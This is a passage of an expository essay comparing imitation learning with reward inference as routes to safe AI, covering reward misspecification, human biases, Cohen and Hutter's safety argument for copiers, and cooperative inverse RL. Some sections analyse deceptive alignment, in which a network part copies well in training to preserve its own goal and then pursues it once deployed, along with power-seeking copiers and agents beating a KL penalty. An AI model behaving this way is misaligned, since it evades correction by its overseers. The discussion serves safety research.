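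The learner's starting knowledge probably explains another part. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, the model did worse under the new conditions after the extra SFT than before it, so it must have lost an ability it already had. RL changes the probabilities of answers that the model already produces, which may disturb its other abilities less. Tang and colleagues found no measurable loss on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision after their robot training. If preserving knowledge is what matters, cloning that protects the original abilities might generalise well too.

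The reward itself may also help, because checking an answer can be simpler than producing one. Checking whether an expression makes 24 requires confirming that it uses the right cards and doing three steps of arithmetic, while finding such an expression may require searching through up to 7,680 combinations of card orders, operations and brackets. A learner with limited data might learn to check reliably long before it could learn to solve the problem directly, and it could then use its checker to practise.

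Gokul Swamy and colleagues made this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), about rewards learned from people's comparisons of answers. When a learner writes more answers and scores them with a reward model, it gets no new information about what people want, because the reward model was itself learned from the original comparisons. In principle, then, a learner that fits its policy directly to those comparisons should do just as well. But RL often does better, and Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because the learner only has to search among policies that do well according to some simple checker, which excludes many complicated ones.

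This is close to Ng and Russell's original claim that a reward is the most succinct description of a task. In both cases, learning a reward helps only when judging an answer is simpler than producing a good one. The learned checker must also stay accurate on the answers the learner produces during practice, which may look quite unlike the ones people compared.

None of these results directly tests reward inference, because none of the learners had to work out a goal from demonstrations alone. People wrote the programs that provide the simulator's success signal and the card game's checker, RECAP uses success labels, and the rewards that Swamy and colleagues studied come from comparisons. In the card game, the model received no further training under the new rule, so it relied on the policy it had already learned, as a clone would, and the reward didn't have to transfer.

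## Is it safer to copy people or to infer what they want?

Nobody can write a reward for everything people care about, so some AI safety researchers hope that machines could infer one by watching us. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this requires a more accurate reward than imitation does. For imitation, the inferred reward can be wrong as long as it produces the right behaviour. But a machine that is supposed to serve someone's interests will act on the reward in situations that person never demonstrated, so the reward itself has to be right.

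Unlike cloning, reward learning needs an accurate model of how a person's choices relate to her aims in order to infer those aims correctly. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, allows only for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones.

### Alice and the deadline

Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes one day and 1 point of effort. The benefit comes later, and finishing early is very slightly better than finishing late. She does nothing for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

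To infer how much she cares about the paper, suppose it is worth either 3 points to her or 0.5, and that she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=4$. If it is worth 3, she gains about 2 points whether she writes it today or tomorrow, so on each of the first eight days she is about equally likely to write or wait. If it is worth 0.5, she loses half a point by writing it and nothing by waiting, so she waits with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})=0.88$.

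She might also care a lot but have a *present bias*, a form of discounting in which everything after today counts for half. Writing today then seems worth $-1+\tfrac12\times3=0.5$, and writing later seems worth $\tfrac12\times(3-1)=1$. Waiting seems half a point better, so she again waits with probability 0.88. On the last day she can't postpone writing, and she writes with probability 0.88.

| Explanation | Chance of six waits in a row | Chance of eight waits, then writing |
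|---|---|---|
| Paper worth 3, no bias | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Paper worth 0.5, no bias | 47% | 4.3% |
| Paper worth 3, present bias | 47% | 32% |

A learner that assumes Alice is near-optimal considers only the two rows without bias. If it starts with equal weight on both, by the sixth day it assigns a 97% probability to her not caring, and still assigns 92% after she has written the paper. A learner that starts with equal weight on all three rows is evenly split between her caring and not caring after six days, and ends up assigning an 88% probability to her caring.

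An AI trained to imitate Alice would put off her papers just as she does. That wouldn't help her much, but the AI wouldn't decide that she should drop them.

Long plans cause a related problem. Suppose a student does boring exercises for 99 days in order to pass an exam on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring exercises predicts 99% of her actions. The theory that she wants to pass could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about how she revises and misses two days, it predicts only 98%, and the learner chooses the wrong theory. The mistake shows up when someone offers her a quicker way to prepare and the learner expects her to refuse. This mistake is even harder to avoid if the data consist of single days from many different students, because only one recording in a hundred would show an exam.

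Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the harm done by people's irrationality with the harm done by misunderstanding it. In simulations, a learner that always assumed Boltzmann rationality did much worse than one that knew which kind of irrationality it was watching. When the learner knew the kind, its performance differed comparatively little from one kind to another. In one example, a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further off. The learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

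### Why more observation does not settle it

The learner watching Alice did better once it considered present bias. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner could not work out what a person wants by considering every possible explanation and choosing the simplest one that fits, even if it could predict the person perfectly.

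They call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour her *planner*, which includes all her biases. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Here are five explanations of the woman who drives to the shop:

| Her planner | Her reward |
|---|---|
| Plans sensibly, with some human biases | Minus one per minute |
| Drives the way she does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
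| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for each action she in fact takes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus one point for each action she in fact takes |
| Does what the sensible planner would do for the opposite reward | Plus one per minute |

All five explanations predict the same driving. Watching the driver under different dynamics doesn't help to choose between them, because each can be extended to fit whatever she does in the new environment. Such observations can narrow down the reward of an optimal driver, as an earlier section explained.

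Simplicity doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Take any planner and reward that fit. A short extra instruction runs the planner on the reward to get the policy, and another turns the policy into a planner that ignores rewards. So if $p_\pi$ is that planner,

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. Since this is true of *every* explanation, including the simplest, the one in which the driver wants nothing is never more than $c$ longer than the simplest. The explanation in which she wants long journeys needs only two extra minus signs compared with the sensible one.

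The result depends on $c$ being small. Someone could invent a strange programming language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to include facts such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

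Inferring the wrong reward can be harmless or disastrous. If the learner decides that the driver gets a point for doing exactly what she does, its best policy is to copy her, and reward inference becomes imitation. If it decides that she wants long journeys, it will make them as long as it can.

People do manage to judge what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't get from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. An obvious one is that people don't consistently aim for the opposite of what they want. But suppose Bob would go on smoking even if a perfect treatment for addiction existed. "Bob values smoking" predicts his behaviour very well in all sorts of circumstances, yet many of us would still call his smoking a mistake, and some wouldn't. A few modest assumptions might be enough for reward inference to work, but a designer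 has to supply them and take a side on cases like Bob's.

### How wrong can the model be?

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate give the learner unlimited data and a wrong model, and ask when it still infers a good enough reward. By their weaker standard, the inferred reward must have the same best policies as the true one, and by their stricter standard it must also rank every other policy in the same order.

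| The learner's model | Gets the best policies right if | Gets the whole ranking right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | the model has no error | never, even with no error |
| Boltzmann rationality | she takes the best action most often in every state | only $\beta$ is wrong |
| Causal entropy | no simple condition known | only the weight on randomness is wrong |

The assumption of Boltzmann rationality works best. A learner that makes it will still find the best policy when a driver's mistakes follow almost any pattern, as long as the action she takes most often in each situation is one of the best available. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because she usually waits even though writing the paper on the first day is slightly better for her.

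None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate find the discount result surprising, since researchers tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. However, their standard is strict, because a reward fails if its best policies differ at all from the right ones. They expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results, but they didn't analyse that case.

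*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the size of the error and reports both a bad result and a good one.

The bad result is for continuous actions, such as steering angles. The learner can get a person's reward badly wrong however closely its model matches her behaviour. To show this, Hong and colleagues start with an imaginary person who behaves as the model predicts, then change how likely she is to choose the exact angles in the recordings. Those few angles make up almost none of her possible behaviour, so by the usual measure she still barely differs from the model, but they are all the learner has seen. A real person is unlikely to differ from the model at exactly the recorded angles.

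The good result rules out such people by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make her more likely to. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward weights and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Then the expected squared error is at most

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,E_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\big],$$

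where $c$ measures how sharply the behaviour identifies the reward, and the average is over the states the person visits. If $c=0.5$ and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves that limit, so under these assumptions it is worth improving the model even if it never becomes perfect.

By this measure, Alice's behaviour deviates considerably from the near-optimal model. The model predicts that she waits half the time, but she waits 88% of the time, a divergence of 0.33 a day. Even if she never worked before the deadline, the divergence would be only 0.69.

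Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these limits are too loose to use as predictions. With four actions and rewards of at most 1, the limit is 40 when the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the person uses 0.8. Even a model that gave the person's usual action a one-in-a-million chance would have a divergence of only about 14.

The experiments were more encouraging. In small grid worlds, Hong and colleagues simulated people who overestimated their control over where they moved, and others who cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, they simulated people who misjudged the engines or were still learning to play. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model of the person.

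They then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. The researchers cloned the pooled recordings to get a "human policy" and gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The more of the human policy a model contained, the more accurately the learner inferred the reward.

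This evidence is weaker than the phrase "real human data" suggests. The reward had only one unknown number, the position of the pad. The improved models were also made by blending in the policy that stood in for the people, so they were certain to approach the truth. A researcher studying people's wider aims has no such policy to blend in and has to guess which biases to include. The theory also assumes that a correct model would identify the reward uniquely, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Finally, it limits the error in the reward but not the resulting harm, and Hong and colleagues note that in some new environments a small error in the reward causes a large loss.

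### The case for copying

A copier avoids all of this by aiming at behaviour that people already show. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced copier would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who had it would accept extinction. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of anyone, and training pushes a copier towards being indistinguishable from a person.

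They then answer six arguments that an advanced copier would be dangerous anyway. The arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky (who made two of them), Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Most of them describe how some part of the system could come to pursue a goal of its own. These are the first five, with the replies:

| How a copier might become dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
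|---|---|
| Predicting people well requires choosing what to think about. The part that makes those choices might seek power in order to predict better. | Its choices have only ever affected the system's own computation, so it has no reason to model their effects on the outside world. |
| The system might suspect that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and plan to insert a harmful "mistake" at the right moment. | Simpler explanations of the same data leave the beings out. |
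| "Do the task perfectly" is a simpler idea than "do the task as a person would", so the system might learn to do it perfectly at any cost. | Nobody in the data ever did a task by first taking over the world, so the two are easy to tell apart. |
| Halfway through a story about an AI that takes over the world, the system might carry on in that role. | It would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know a plan that would work. |
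| To simulate people's planning, the system must contain a planner, which might carry out plans of its own. | A planner inside a simulation only outputs a plan. Something else would have to carry it out. |

The argument from Hubinger and colleagues, known as *deceptive alignment*, is probably the strongest. It doesn't require the copier to make any errors in training, so no test on held-back recordings could detect the problem. Adapted to copying, it goes like this:

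1. Training produces a network that contains a part with its own goal.
2. That part works out that it is in training, and that training will alter it if the network copies badly.
3. It therefore lets the network copy well, so that its goal survives.
4. Once people start using the system, it pursues that goal.

Cohen and Hutter first reply that the part in question would have no reason to believe what step 2 requires. To help predict the people being copied, it needs to know a lot about the world they live in. But it has never seen its own choices change anything outside the current calculation, and it doesn't need to think of itself as something that will still exist after the next update.

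Their other reply is that such a part could not protect itself. During training, it only approves the output of the part that imitates people. A fixed "yes" would do that just as well, so further training should repurpose its parameters for something more useful, whatever its goals. They describe this as "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built. The argument becomes more complicated if the two parts share parameters.

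Both replies seem reasonable for a system that learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The first is much weaker for methods such as DAgger and RECAP, in which the learner trains on situations created by its own actions. A part of such a system would be exposed to the effects of its choices on the world and on its later training. On the second reply, training removes a part faster when it makes the copying worse, so a part that does no harm to the copying might last a long time in a network with parameters to spare. Cohen and Hutter report no experiment on how long it would last.

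The simple argument also has a gap. No one has ever been able to take total control of humanity, so the recordings don't show what people would do if they could. A copier with that power would be in an unfamiliar situation, and its behaviour would depend on how it generalised. It may be more reassuring that a system trained to do what people do has no obvious way to acquire such power. The conclusion is only about extinction, and a perfect copy of people would still commit fraud about as often as they do.

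### When the copy is imperfect

Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced copier will copy well. In the Arbital essay with the block-stacking robot, Christiano accepts that "it never does anything you wouldn't do" would be a valuable guarantee. But he objects that a real system will be unable to match people in many ways, even if it exceeds them in others. Its behaviour will then depend on how it approximates what it can't match, so the guarantee no longer holds. Nor would we always want that guarantee, since the robot's best option was one the person never took.

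An approximation can go wrong in odd ways. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star that the learner can't reach. In adversarial imitation, the classifier may learn to label any player who collects a star as human, and so reward the learner for trying. The learner could then spend the whole game chasing stars and score almost nothing, even though it could have matched the person's score by ignoring them. If someone worked out that the classifier was relying on the stars, the person could fix this by demonstrating again without collecting any.

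After training a model to copy people, developers usually train it further with a reward. To keep some of the safety of copying, they add a penalty for behaving too differently from the original copy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) proves that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent when the copy is a Bayesian predictor, one that weighs many hypotheses about the person it imitates.

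A penalty of this kind can be weak partly because a cautious predictor gives every plan some probability. The usual penalty is proportional to $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{copy})$. If the copy gives a harmful plan a probability of one in a million, an agent that always follows the plan has a divergence of $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 14. Making the plan a thousand times less likely under the copy adds only about 7, and a large enough reward outweighs the penalty in both cases.

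Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to show exactly the failure they predict, though an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the failure is relevant in practice. They propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do", but this alternative is so far only theoretical.

### How wrong copies and wrong rewards fail

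In an unfamiliar situation, a flawed copy of someone's behaviour and a flawed reward tend to fail in different ways. In the earlier example, matching the driver's feature totals produced weights that gave 4.5 points for every minute on the main road, which did no harm on the usual trips. But if the learner keeps those weights and computes a new policy for a car that is free to turn round, the best policy is to drive up and down the main road for ever. A clone of the driver in the same car still goes to the shop, although the clone was the one that did badly when the council closed the main road.

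Better planning makes a wrong reward more dangerous, because a learner that searches more thoroughly for high scores is more likely to find the actions that the reward overrates most. Cloning involves no such search, so a clone's errors are usually closer to habit or confusion. They can still be just as bad, because small errors can compound and a policy can skilfully pursue the wrong goal without using a reward to choose its actions, as the CoinRun agent did.

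One advantage of a reward is that a person may be able to read it. Someone who sees "plus 4.5 per minute on the main road" can tell that something is wrong before the car moves. A clone's mistaken habits are much harder to find in the parameters of a neural network, but a reward that is itself a large network loses this advantage.

### A machine that stays unsure

The driver's learner did so much damage with the wrong reward partly because it treated its estimate of the reward as certain. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes that a robot should aim to get a person what she wants, and keep learning what that is, rather than adopt her reward as its own. If it sees that she likes coffee in the morning, it should want her to have coffee, not want coffee for itself.

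Inferring what a person wants can be described as a game between her and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only she knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches her. It can choose its best action from the current state and these probabilities, without remembering everything she did.

In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1-\theta$, and the robot knows only that $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

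Suppose every value of $\theta$ is equally likely at first. A robot that has learned nothing should make 50 of each, which is worth 50 points whatever she prefers. If it knew $\theta$, it would average about 68 points. So a robot that knows it is uncertain has a reason to learn more about $\theta$, and to avoid the extremes until it does.

The person also has a reason to teach. Suppose $\theta=0.52$. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, for 1.04 points. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 points to her. If they both understand that making one of each signals no strong preference, she can do that instead. She loses 0.04 points on her own items but gains 3.2 because the robot makes 50 of each. Ordinary reward inference assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching, so it would mistake this lesson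 for her natural behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if alone is not, in general, the best way for a person to demonstrate.

Working out the best strategies is hard when there are many possible rewards. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that is exponentially faster and no longer assumes that the person is rational. In the larger problems they solved, the person was better off because she taught through her actions and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

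The robot still needs a model of how she behaves, even if that model allows for mistakes. Its uncertainty protects her only while the right explanation is among those it considers. Suppose the robot is Alice's assistant and wants only what she wants. It considers only two explanations, that she cares about the paper or that she doesn't, and makes no allowance for present bias. By the sixth day it is 97% sure that she doesn't want the paper written, and sees little to gain from asking her.
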